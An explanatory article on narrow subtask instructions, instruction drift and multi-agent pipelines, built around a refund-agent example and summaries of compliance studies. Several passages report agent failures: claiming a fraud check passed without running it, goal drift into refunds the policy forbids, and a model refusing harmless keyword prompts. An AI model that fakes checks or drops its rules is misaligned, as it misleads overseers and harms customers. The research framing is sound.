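# Narrow subtask instructions and instruction drift in multi-agent language-model pipelines

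## What are narrow subtask instructions, and what is instruction drift?

A large language model produces text in response to text. Developers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop in which it reads its context, acts (often by calling a tool such as a database search), and reads the result before acting again. The context is all the text the model reads before its next output, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. It begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for the whole run. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026), a survey of agent systems, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that assembles the context, runs the loop and carries out the actions.

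Long tasks come with long instructions. Many developers split the task into parts and write narrow subtask instructions, which are prompts that contain only what one step or role needs, instead of giving all the instructions to one agent. Often they arrange several agents in a pipeline, where each works on what earlier ones produced. They hope that an agent with less to read will forget less, skip less work and follow its instructions more closely. Much of what they hope to reduce is instruction drift, a fall in compliance with an unchanged instruction as a run goes on.

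### One refund procedure, three layouts

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refund requests in four steps. In the Identify step, the model finds the order and confirms that the person asking for the refund is the buyer. In Decide, it checks the request against the returns policy. In Pay, it issues the refund, and in Reply, it writes to the customer and closes the case.

The shop has twenty rules for this. Sixteen of them apply to only one step each, with four rules per step. The Decide step, for example, includes a fraud check and a thirty-day limit, which does not apply to goods that arrived broken. The Pay step allows money to go only to the card that was used for the order. The other four rules are standing instructions, which apply to every step: never repeat a card number, write in the customer's language, record each tool call under the case number, and never promise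 a payment date.

In the simplest layout, one agent has all twenty rules in its system prompt and works through the whole case. It can look ahead, go back, and decide for itself when a step is over.

With step-by-step delivery, the same agent gets the four standing rules at the start and then the rules for one step at a time. A program releases the rules for the next step only when the agent reports that it has finished the current one.

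The shop can also use four agents. Each agent's system prompt contains the four rules for its own step and, if the developer remembered to copy them, the four standing rules. Each agent starts with a fresh context that lacks the history of earlier steps, so it gets all its information about the case from a handoff, in which one agent passes work and information to the next, often as a short note.

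| At the Reply step | One agent, all rules | One agent, one step at a time | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the context | 20 | 20, of which 12 belong to earlier steps | 8 |
| History in the context | everything since the first message | everything since the first message | a note from the Pay agent |
| Who started the step | the agent | a program | a program |

The same eight rules apply at the Reply step in every column. An agent with the full prompt has to work out which eight of the twenty rules they are, and the more it fails, the closer its instruction load (the number of instructions a model must obey at the same time) is in effect to twenty. Step-by-step delivery gives the agent only the rules for the current step, although the old rules stay in the transcript unless the harness removes them. Using four agents also keeps each agent's instructions short, but an agent may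 lack a rule it needs. For example, if the Pay agent copies the card number into its note and the Reply agent doesn't have the rule on card numbers, the number may end up in the customer's e-mail.

### Common designs

What each agent reads, and who chooses the next step, are enough to tell the common designs apart.

In a fixed pipeline, a program calls the agents in an order that the developer set in advance. Each agent reads its own prompt and the output of the agents before it. Anthropic calls such systems "workflows" and reserves "agents" for systems in which the model chooses its next step. In *Building effective agents*, a commentary on Anthropic's advice, Willison gives the example of one call that writes a document and a second that translates it. A fixed refund pipeline would run all four steps every time, even when the Identify step shows that the customer has written to the wrong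 shop.

An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task, instructs other agents and collects their results. The agents under it are called subagents, and each has its own context and instructions. *LEGOMem* (Han, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for office tasks. The orchestrator drafts a plan, then at each turn proposes the next subtask based on what has happened so far and assigns it to a suitable subagent, such as the one for e-mail or the one for spreadsheets. The subagent makes its tool calls and sends back a summary. The orchestrator then updates its record of the task and either continues or, if progress has stalled, makes a new plan. The model acting as orchestrator therefore chooses the order of the subtasks that the subagents carry out.

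According to *Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 3)* (2026), a practitioner's account, developers used to write specialist roles by hand, but the calling agent now often writes the subtask prompt during the run. In the refund case, the Pay agent then gets the standing rule on card numbers only if the orchestrator passes it on.

A state machine is a program that records which stage a case has reached and permits only certain moves from there. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, documents a version in which a tool call changes a stored variable, and the change either brings in another agent or gives the current agent a different prompt and different tools. LangChain lists this under "handoffs", a narrower use of the word than the one above. When the state changes, the refund agent would lose its Decide prompt and receive its Pay prompt, along with the tool that moves money.

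A closely related method is to deliver instructions one step at a time. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, built a server that gives an agent one step of a written business procedure and withholds the next until the agent returns a record of what it did. They call a decomposition "enforced" when software outside the model controls the order of the steps, and "advisory" when the model is given the steps but controls their order itself, as the single agent with twenty rules does.

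In the remaining design, one agent does the work and loads instructions as it needs them. These instructions are stored in files as procedures called "skills". According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the system prompt receives only each skill's name and a brief description at startup. The agent opens the full instructions when a request seems to match, and a skill may bring further files with it. Developers call this progressive disclosure. The reason for it, according to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), is that detailed instructions can become noise in a long context. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) reports that this approach uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) and is more reliable than loading every skill in full, but runs more slowly. Because the agent decides what to open, it may never read the fraud check if that sits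 in its own file, and even if it does, no mechanism makes it follow the instructions.

Developers also combine these designs. LangChain's *Multi agent* page gives the example of subagents that load skills of their own.

### Forgetting, drift and shortcuts

People who complain that an agent "lost the plot" may mean any of several failures, and narrow instructions don't necessarily help with all of them.

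Forgetting is the simplest case. The customer wrote in the first message that the kettle arrived cracked. By the time the agent reaches Decide, it has read a long order history, and it applies the thirty-day limit as if the kettle had arrived undamaged. The harness may have cut the message to save space, or the model may not have used it even though it was still there.

Instruction drift is a decline in an agent's compliance with an instruction that remains in place. For example, an agent told to mask a card number does so in its first ten replies but prints the number in its fourteenth. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the term and a way to measure drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in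 French. To test the chatbot at a given round, they replaced the message it was about to receive with a fixed probe question, and a short program scored the answer's compliance from 0 to 1. Because the question stays the same, a lower score at round eight than at round one suggests that the conversation in between reduced compliance.

In 200 such conversations, using pairs of prompts from a set of 100 system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt. It even began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen and could only pick up from the partner's messages. That model is long out of date, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work from 2026 that again found compliance falling as conversations got longer, across several model architectures.

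Goal drift changes what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas instruction drift may change only how the agent goes about it. For example, the refund agent is told to settle requests by the policy. It spends many messages on a temporary subgoal, calming an angry customer, then carries that subgoal into Decide and approves a refund that the policy forbids. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a test on this pattern. Their agent manages a simulated share portfolio. Its system prompt sets a lasting goal, such as low carbon emissions, but tells it to pursue profit first, until the fund reaches a certain size. The test measures whether the agent then returns to the lasting goal.

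They score two kinds of failure. For drift through action, they compare the share of the budget that the agent puts into goal-aligned stocks with the share in a baseline run without the temporary phase. If the baseline agent puts in 80 percent and the tested agent 60 percent, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the agent's failure to sell what it bought during the temporary phase. A refund agent would show this kind of drift if it left in place a goodwill credit that it had granted only to calm the customer.

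A shortcut is a way of seeming to finish a task without doing the required work. For example, the refund agent writes "fraud check passed" without running the check, then issues the refund. If the customer was honest, the outcome is correct, and the agent passes any test based only on outcomes. Schabert and Peters call such answers ungrounded. In practice, they count an answer as ungrounded if it is correct but the agent called fewer than half of the tools the procedure requires. When four models had the whole procedure in the system prompt, between 31 and 49 percent of each model's correct answers in a domain of business checks were ungrounded.

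The final answer alone is not enough to tell these failures apart. An agent that prints the card number in its first reply has not drifted, because it never complied. It may have been given too many instructions at once, or the model may be too weak to follow the rule. If an agent prints the number in its fourteenth reply but can still recite the rule when asked, it has not forgotten the rule. A skipped fraud check shows up only in the log of tool calls. A remedy for one failure can also cause another. Giving Decide a fresh context removes the long conversation in which drift sets in, but it also removes the remark about the cracked kettle unless the note includes it.

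### The claim and where it came from

In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 5, Multi-Agent Collaboration*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng gave two reasons to split a task among agents. The first was that a model prompted to focus on one thing at a time can do better. Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept a million tokens when he wrote, but he observed that models' ability to understand such long inputs was mixed. The second reason, which he thought perhaps more important, was that roles help the developer break down a complex task. He conceded that the quality of what several agents produce together is hard to predict.

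The claim, stated precisely enough to test, is that given the same model and task, an agent that reads only what its current step requires should follow more of its instructions and omit less of the work than an agent that reads everything. One reason to doubt this is that, as Schabert and Peters point out, an agent confined to its current step can't check that step against later ones or make up for an error in the procedure. They compare the agent to a worker under a strict checklist, who is more consistent but less able to notice when the checklist is wrong.

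Narrow subtask instructions are older than today's agents. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, used them on tasks that GPT-3 struggled with, such as picking out the third letter of every word in a name and joining the letters. One prompt listed sub-questions, and each sub-question went to a handler with its own prompt. One handler split the name into words, another found the letter, and a third joined the results. The researchers compared the handlers to a software library, whose parts a programmer can repair or replace separately. Separate prompts also left room for more worked examples of each sub-task, which mattered because GPT-3 could take in only 2,049 tokens.

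A year later, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, assigned the parts of a task to five job roles in a simulated software company, from product manager to tester. The roles passed each other structured documents, and each subscribed only to the documents relevant to it because, they wrote, sharing everything with everyone can lead to information overload. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, divided software development into design, coding and testing, and wrote new prompts for each subtask. They carried forward only the solutions from earlier phases, not the conversations. They expected this to keep the agents from being overwhelmed and to help them concentrate, which is nearly the claim above.

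Their evidence for it was weak. On their own set of software requests, Qian and colleagues gave ChatDev a quality score of 0.40, against 0.14 for GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system. But MetaGPT, which also divides the work among roles, scored only 0.15 in the same comparison, so the division into roles alone cannot explain ChatDev's lead.

### Four changes at once

Khot and colleagues ran a control that later work often lacks. They wrote out the whole letter-picking procedure, sub-task by sub-task, in a single prompt, so that the model had the same method without the separation. The separate prompts still performed better, so the method alone does not explain their advantage. The control does not show which aspect of the separation helped, because each handler had a shorter prompt, saw only its own sub-question, answered in its own call, and left a program to carry the result onward.

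Moving from one refund agent to four has the same problem. It usually changes four things at once: each prompt contains fewer instructions, the history is shorter, a separate agent does each step, and something outside that agent controls the order of the steps.

Yet a developer could make each change without the others. To reduce the instructions alone, the shop would strike the other steps' rules from the prompt at each step and leave the conversation as it is. It could keep all twenty rules in view and clear out old tool results, which shortens only the history. It could hire, so to speak, a separate Reply agent and hand it all twenty rules with the complete transcript. Or it could leave the single agent exactly as it was and have a program lock the refund tool until the log contains a fraud check. The common designs fall somewhere in between:

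| Design | Fewer instructions per prompt | Shorter history | Separate agent | Outside control of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline of agents | yes | yes | yes | yes, by a program |
| Orchestrator with subagents | yes, for the subagents | yes, for the subagents | yes | yes, usually by another model |
| State machine that swaps prompts | yes | only if the program clears it | optional | yes, by a program |
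| Step-by-step delivery | yes, though old steps stay in the transcript | no | no | yes, by a program |
| Skills on demand | yes, until the agent has loaded many | no | no | no |

Interpreting an experiment's result requires placing the experiment in this table. Schabert and Peters, for example, gave both of their conditions the same procedure text and ran the step-by-step condition as one continuous session. They varied how many instructions the agent saw at a time together with who controlled the order, so their results don't measure the effect of fresh contexts or additional agents. If a study finds that a team of four agents outperforms a single agent, the result supports only the full combination of changes. A shop that acted on it might pay for three extra agents when a lock on the refund tool would have been enough, and researchers have since found cases where merging subagents back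 into one agent works better.

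## Does a model obey each instruction less well when it has more of them?

The first of the four changes, fewer instructions per prompt, is the easiest to test alone. Researchers give a model one task, such as writing an essay, and vary only the number of instructions that come with it.

They report two figures. Compliance per instruction is the share of rules that the model obeyed, counted over all its responses. Compliance with all instructions is the share of responses in which it broke no rule. If a model obeys each of ten rules 93 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it obeys all ten in only 48 percent of its responses (0.93 to the tenth power). The second figure therefore falls as rules are added, even if the model obeys each rule as often as before. Splitting the instructions among agents can help only if the first figure falls too. It does fall in most of the models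 tested, though by very different amounts.

### Current models

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models one to twelve rules for writing a short text. In one sample prompt, the model must write an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, using no word longer than eight letters and including the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs checked whether the models followed each rule, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement.

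Averaged over the 15 models, compliance per rule was about 72 percent with a single rule, and each further rule cut it to 92.2 percent of its previous level. The models differed widely, with Claude 4.7 Opus keeping 97.7 percent of its compliance with each added rule and DeepSeek V4 Pro keeping 72.1 percent. The share of responses that followed every rule fell much faster. GPT-5.5, the best model in the test, broke at least one rule in more than half of its responses once it had seven rules. Claude 4.7 Opus reached that point at six rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

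As rules were added, compliance with structural rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about which words to use. The programs also gave partial credit, so that 48 words against a target of 50 counted as nearly right. Compliance fell most for rules on which models earned high partial credit but seldom passed. The models apparently understood and remembered these rules but failed to keep following them while writing. Asking a model to plan first made no difference. Letting it correct its own answer, or try five times, helped it follow only one or two more rules.

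In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write essays under as many as 160 rules. Five rules, including a word count and an exact closing sentence, appeared in every prompt, and the rest required or banned particular words. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 percent of essays with ten rules, 75 percent with twenty, 24 percent with forty, and none with eighty. If it had obeyed each of forty rules as reliably as each of ten, about 77 percent of the forty-rule essays would have followed every rule. The larger prompts also had a higher share of the easier word rules, which should have helped.

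As instructions are added, models also follow a smaller share of them when they have a problem to solve at the same time. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96 percent of its instructions on school mathematics problems when given one, 85 percent when given five and 59 percent when given twenty. GPT-5-mini fell from 94 to 21 percent over the same range, although it matched Sonnet on programming tasks.

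### Hundreds of keywords

Much of the practical advice about instruction counts comes from IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues ran on 20 models in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). Each model writes a business report that must include every word on a list of 10 to 500 words, and a program searches the report for each one. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68 percent of them.

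Accuracy declined in three patterns as the word list grew. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before they answer, stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily from the start. Llama 4 Scout fell steeply with the first few dozen words, and models with this pattern levelled off at 7 to 15 percent. The researchers separated words that a model left out from words that it altered, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Omissions came to outnumber alterations as the list grew, and at 500 words Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it altered. Models also missed words late in the list more often than early ones, most of all with 150 to 200 words. This bias faded with very long lists because the models missed words throughout the list.

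The 68 percent figure is out of date. In May 2026 Arize, which sells monitoring tools for agents, repeated the test and found current models that include all 500 words (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*). GPT-5.5 stayed at 99 percent with up to 5,000 required words. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worst, started omitting words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. The test also produced new kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some prompts, apparently because a safety filter reacted to chance combinations of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

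Arize concludes that developers now have much less reason to keep instruction files short and send the rest to subagents. Its test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, which the company partly acknowledges by noting that including named words is only a proxy for following instructions in general. GPT-5.5 can include nearly all of 5,000 keywords, but it fails more than half the time on seven of Vasileva's rules. Part of the gap comes from the choice of figure, since a model that includes 99 percent of 5,000 keywords still misses about fifty. The rest comes from the kind of rule, because a model only has to write a keyword once, whereas a banned letter restricts every word it writes. The number of instructions is therefore a poor measure of how hard a prompt is to obey.

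### The same task with more rules

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests that keep the task the same and change only the number of rules. ManyIFEval has 216 writing tasks, each with one to ten rules about things like length, keywords and punctuation. StyleMBPP has 500 small Python problems, each with one to six coding style rules. The tests were run on ten models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Programs checked whether the responses followed the rules. With ten rules, the programs passed 21 percent of responses, while GPT-4o acting as judge passed 66 percent of the same responses.

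On ManyIFEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed each rule 95 percent of the time when it had one rule and 93 percent when it had ten, but the rate at which it followed all its rules fell from 95 to 48 percent. At a constant 95 percent per rule, it would still have followed all ten only about 60 percent of the time, so roughly three quarters of the fall comes from having more rules to follow rather than from following each one less well. GPT-4o's compliance per rule fell further, from 94 to 85 percent, and it followed all ten only 21 percent of the time. Rules about lengths and counts were the hardest for GPT-4o even when it had only one rule to follow.

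On StyleMBPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines to 79 characters in 97 percent of programs when that was its only style rule, but in 2 percent when it had five others. Its code worked about as well in both cases. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, uses this result to criticise this whole type of test. When several rules govern one text, each rule narrows the ways of satisfying the others, so the task gets harder as rules are added. For example, one of the five other rules required a licence notice, and a model that pasted the notice in as long lines would break the 79-character limit however well it remembered that limit. Splitting the rules among agents would not remove this conflict, because the finished file must still satisfy both rules. The same criticism applies to IFScale, where every keyword has to fit into one coherent report.

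Kutomanov therefore designed rules that cannot interfere with one another. The model receives a meaningless stream of nouns and a list of replacements, such as "stone" for "lake", and must copy the stream with the replacements made. A program compares each position with the correct answer and distinguishes wrong words, lines with a word missing or added, and answers too disordered to match beyond some point. In 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the model still followed each rule less reliably as the number of rules grew. It could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95 percent of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the stream needed replacing. So growing conflict between rules can't fully explain the decline, at least in this model.

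### What splitting can gain

Let N be the total number of rules, and let p(n) be the chance that the model obeys any one rule when n rules share its prompt. If slips are independent, the chance that one agent with the full prompt obeys every rule is p(N) to the power N. If the rules are divided among several prompts of n rules each, that chance becomes p(n) to the power N. The exponent is still N because all N rules must still be obeyed.

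If an agent's prompt has twenty rules and p(20) is 0.95, the agent obeys all of them 36 percent of the time. If splitting the rules into prompts of five raises compliance per rule to 0.98, the chance that all twenty are obeyed rises to 67 percent, and the average number of broken rules falls from 1 to 0.4. If compliance stays at 0.95 however short the prompt is, the chance stays at 36 percent. Small improvements per rule matter more when the list is longer, because the chance of obeying every rule is the compliance per rule raised to the power of the number of rules.

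Harada and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate with real models. The last column below squares the measured share of responses that obeyed all five rules, as if two agents had handled five rules each.

| Model | Per rule, 5 in the prompt | Per rule, 10 in the prompt | All 10 obeyed, one prompt | All 10 obeyed, two prompts of 5 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98% | 98% | 78% | 81% |
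| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 93% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 85% | 21% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 72% | 2% | 10% |

The two strongest models would gain three or four percentage points, and GPT-4o would gain eleven. A similar calculation from Eliav's results suggests that strong models gain more when the list is longer. Splitting twenty rules into two prompts of ten would raise Sonnet 5 from 75 to about 88 percent, and splitting forty rules into four prompts of ten would raise it from 24 to about 77 percent.

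These estimates assume that each agent's rules apply to its own part of the work. That is mostly true in the refund case, where checking a policy and writing an e-mail are separate tasks. The estimates would be too optimistic for two agents taking turns on one essay, because the second could undo what the first got right.

### Are the slips independent?

Harada and colleagues tested whether multiplying the success rates of individual rules predicts how often a model obeys all of them. For prompts with ten rules on ManyIFEval, multiplying the rates measured with each rule alone gave predictions that were off by 34 percentage points on average. Using the rates measured for the same rules alongside nine others cut the average error to 2 points. Multiplying is therefore a good approximation if the rates come from prompts with the same number of rules. The first method's failure is further evidence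 that p(n) changes with n, which the case for splitting depends on.

Using one p for all rules is a riskier simplification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed an average of 80 percent of six style rules, which would predict that 26 percent of its programs follow all six. Only 1 percent did, because it almost always broke the line-length rule. Multiplying the six separate rates instead brings the average prediction error across models back to 1 percentage point. If a model almost always breaks one rule, a developer may do better to fix that rule, or enforce it with a program, than to split all six among more agents.

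Vasileva looked at 601 pairs of rules and found that failing one rule was almost unrelated to failing the other. The average was 0.067 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rules always fail together. The weak relation came from shared features of the text. For example, one wrong sentence count breaks every rule that depends on it. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* reports clearer conflicts between some pairs, most of which involve an instruction to answer in the JSON data format.

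The formula shouldn't be applied to averages over several models. At eight rules, Vasileva's models obeyed about 41 percent of rules on average, which would imply a flawless response less than once in a thousand. The actual rate was 5.7 percent, largely because the strong models in the pool succeed far more often than the average would imply.

### Dormant rules and standing rules

All these tests involve a single response, with no tools or long history, so they don't measure how compliance declines over a long run. Most of their rules concern form, and few resemble a thirty-day limit with an exception for broken goods. Prompts from real applications appear to be harder to follow. Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a test built from such prompts with about twelve constraints each, in which the best model fully obeyed fewer than 30 percent of the prompts.

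The tests also differ from the refund prompt in that every rule in them applies to the response the model is writing. When the refund agent with the full prompt writes its reply, twelve of its twenty rules don't apply. If those twelve don't distract the agent, removing them won't improve p(n). If they distract it as much as rules that do apply, removing them gives the full gain from going from twenty rules to eight. These experiments don't show which is closer to the truth.

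Moving a rule can also affect compliance by itself. With 160 rules, Eliav found that moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. Step-by-step delivery involves a similar move when rules arrive in later messages.

Standing instructions limit how narrow a prompt can be, because every agent needs its own copy of them. However finely the shop divides the work, each prompt must include the four standing rules and at least one rule of its own, unless a program handles some of the standing rules.

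Standing rules also create more chances for error. Over a whole case, sixteen rules apply once and four apply at each of four steps, so rules must be followed 32 times however the four steps are divided among agents. Suppose compliance per rule is 0.95 with twenty rules in the prompt and 0.98 with eight. The single agent then handles a case without error 19 percent of the time, and the four agents 52 percent. If the shop then splits every step in two, each prompt shrinks to six rules, but the standing rules apply at eight steps and the total rises from 32 to 48. Compliance per rule would have to rise from 98 to about 98.7 percent to keep the result at 52 percent. If sixteen of the twenty rules were standing ones, dividing the work among four agents would still leave seventeen rules in each prompt.

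## Why do instructions lose force during a long run?

Unlike the models in those single-response tests, a refund agent writes many messages in one case. Its twenty rules stay the same throughout. Only the history after them changes, as customer messages, order records, tool results and the agent's own replies are added.

Researchers have proposed four causes for the fall in compliance during a long run. The instruction may be too far back from the point where the agent needs it. Other text may dilute it. The agent may repeat its own earlier errors and violations, or it may replace its goal with a temporary subgoal. In an ordinary run all four grow together, so developers can't separate them by plotting compliance against length. They need to know which cause is at work because a fresh context removes the history, whereas a reminder only adds a copy of the instruction at the end of it.

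### Distance and dilution

When a language model produces its next token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so the average weight per token falls as the context grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 10 percent of it in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1 percent in a context of 20,000. Real models don't spread it evenly, but Li and colleagues proposed a shrinking share of attention as a cause of the drift in their chatbots and called it attention decay.

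They also tried to reverse it with a method called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down everything else so that the total stays at 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. They reported that this kind of scaling seemed to work without retraining, but it changes the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model from its maker can't normally use it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* attributes to Patel and colleagues (2026) the more pessimistic view that attention has no way to strengthen the focus on a task as competing material accumulates.

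Older studies tested how the position of a fact, rather than an instruction, affects whether models find it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) moved the document that contained an answer to different places among irrelevant ones. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), models did worst when the document was in the middle of the input and better when it was near the beginning or the end. This pattern would favour a system prompt, which comes at the beginning. However, *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text. In long inputs, they often found a fact more reliably in the middle than at the start.

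How well a model uses each part of its context also depends on its training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in short passages anywhere in a long text, and the model became considerably better at using information in the middle. No position in the context is safe for an instruction in every model.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, ran a comparable test on an instruction. They used the system prompt to tell gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to finish with a line giving its answer in a fixed form. The question, at the other end of the context, was a word problem with six arithmetic operations. They put up to about 63,000 tokens of prose without digits between the two, presented as earlier material from the session. They used the same 100 problems at each of five lengths and sampled two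 responses per problem, for 200 calls per length.

| Tokens in the context | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

At the longest length, 51 responses lacked the answer line, but 47 of those contained the right number. In those cases, the model had solved the problem but hadn't presented the result as instructed.

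The padding contained no errors for the model to copy and no competing goal, so irrelevant text can weaken an instruction without the other causes. The pilot can't separate the effects of distance and dilution, because the padding both pushed the instruction further back and added to the text around it. Putting the same padding before the instruction would have separated them. The result also comes from one small model with little room to reason. Anchan and Sen kept only the last 200 characters of each response, though those endings showed no obvious sign that the model had run out of space.

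### One set of responses, two curves

As length increases, the model can still calculate, but it follows the instruction to include an answer line less often. When a program rejects any of these thousand responses that lack the line, the failure rate rises from 5.5 to 29.5 percent. A developer who grades the same responses by the number alone would miss this effect, because those results barely change with length.

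Even small choices in grading can change the curve. Anchan and Sen found that a cruder program, which took the last whole number in a response as the answer, produced yet another curve. When the answer line was missing, it sometimes counted a remainder as the result.

They suggest that conflicting findings about single agents and teams may partly reflect this choice of what to grade. A study may find a great deal for a fresh context to repair if it grades form, but nothing if it grades only results. Likewise, if the refund shop counts only correct refunds, it may see no decline over a long case, even though the agent has stopped recording its tool calls under the case number. The flat arithmetic curve also doesn't hold for every task. In a second experiment, where each step depended on earlier ones, the same model's errors rose steeply with length.

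### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tests whether rules that forbid something fade faster than rules that, like the answer line, require the model to add something. All 4,416 trials, across 12 models from eight providers, build on one scripted conversation in which an engineer asks an agent to investigate a failing web application.

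At the second turn, the user tells the agent to read a policy file and acknowledge its eight rules. Three require a status label at the start, an audit marker at the end and an incident number. The other five prohibit bullet points, the first person, headings, code blocks and the word "however". The user then asks for further investigation until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user requests a detailed report on the incident. A program checks the report against all eight rules. Most combinations of model, turn and condition had 30 trials.

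In the control condition, the agent had three tools. In the main experimental condition, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. For two models, Gamage also ran a condition with 20 equally elaborate descriptions of neutral monitoring tools, to check whether the length or the content of the added text was responsible.

At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every report and used forbidden bullet points in 63 percent of them. Gamage published results rule by rule for four models. The table shows the percentage of reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points.

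| Model and condition | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3, extra tools | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5, extra tools | 10 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Nemotron 120B, extra tools | 43 | 37 | 40 | 23 | 33 | 40 |
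| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B, extra tools | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |

Long conversations don't always cause this decline. Mistral and Qwen included the incident number in every report at every depth. Gemma broke the bullet ban only twice in 363 trials, for reasons that Gamage couldn't establish.

The evidence for the title's general claim is weaker than the figures for bullet points suggest. The ban on bullet points was the only one of the five prohibitions that all three susceptible models often broke. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100 percent at turn 5 to 53 percent at turn 25 without the extra tools. Every model followed the other prohibitions at least 87 percent of the time, including the ban on the first person, which Gamage had classed as hard. But Qwen added the audit marker, an easy requirement, in fewer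 than half of its reports at every depth. Neither the type of rule nor its rated difficulty predicts these results well.

A better predictor may be how strongly a rule opposes what the model would otherwise write. In a long technical report, a model is likely to use bullet points and seldom needs the word "I". Gamage gives a similar explanation, that the model must override a habit in every response and returns to it as the policy file gets less attention. Reports written late in the conversation may also have been longer, which would have given the model more chances to break a rule, and the study didn't adjust for length.

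The extra tools are evidence about dilution because tool descriptions normally come at the start of the context, before the conversation, so they add text without moving the rules further from the report. They hurt Qwen badly from the start. In Mistral they made a difference at turn 5 and almost none afterwards, so 10,000 additional tokens did little compared with a few more rounds of conversation. But in a regression over nearly all trials, the number of tokens predicted failure and the number of turns did not, so the study leaves unclear which of them matters. The neutral descriptions produced 38 percent of the cloud tools' effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. At least in those two models, text that resembled the task diluted the rules more than unrelated text of the same length.

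For the other eight models, Gamage gives only the share of reports that broke at least one rule. Between turns 5 and 25, without the extra tools, that share rose from 3 to 47 percent in Llama 3.3 70B and from 23 to 70 percent in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial at every depth, so its failures don't count as drift.

If the pattern extends to rules with real consequences, monitoring could miss some violations. The refund agent leaves a visible mark each time it obeys its rule about recording tool calls, but not when it obeys the rule against repeating a card number. A shop that checked its logs only for case numbers would find nothing wrong, even if the agent had begun to print card numbers. However, Gamage tested only formatting rules and leaves rules about credentials and private data for later work.

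### Errors that breed errors

A model may keep following a requirement because it keeps seeing examples of its own compliance. Once Mistral has begun twelve responses with the status label, it can begin the thirteenth the same way by continuing the pattern. A ban on bullet points gives the model no such visible example to copy when it complies. If it breaks the ban at turn 10, however, the bulleted list is still in view at turn 16, and the model may copy that instead. Gamage acknowledges that the study can't separate this effect from a loss of attention. That would require replacing the model's earlier responses with ones that follow every instruction, then testing it again at the same depth in the conversation.

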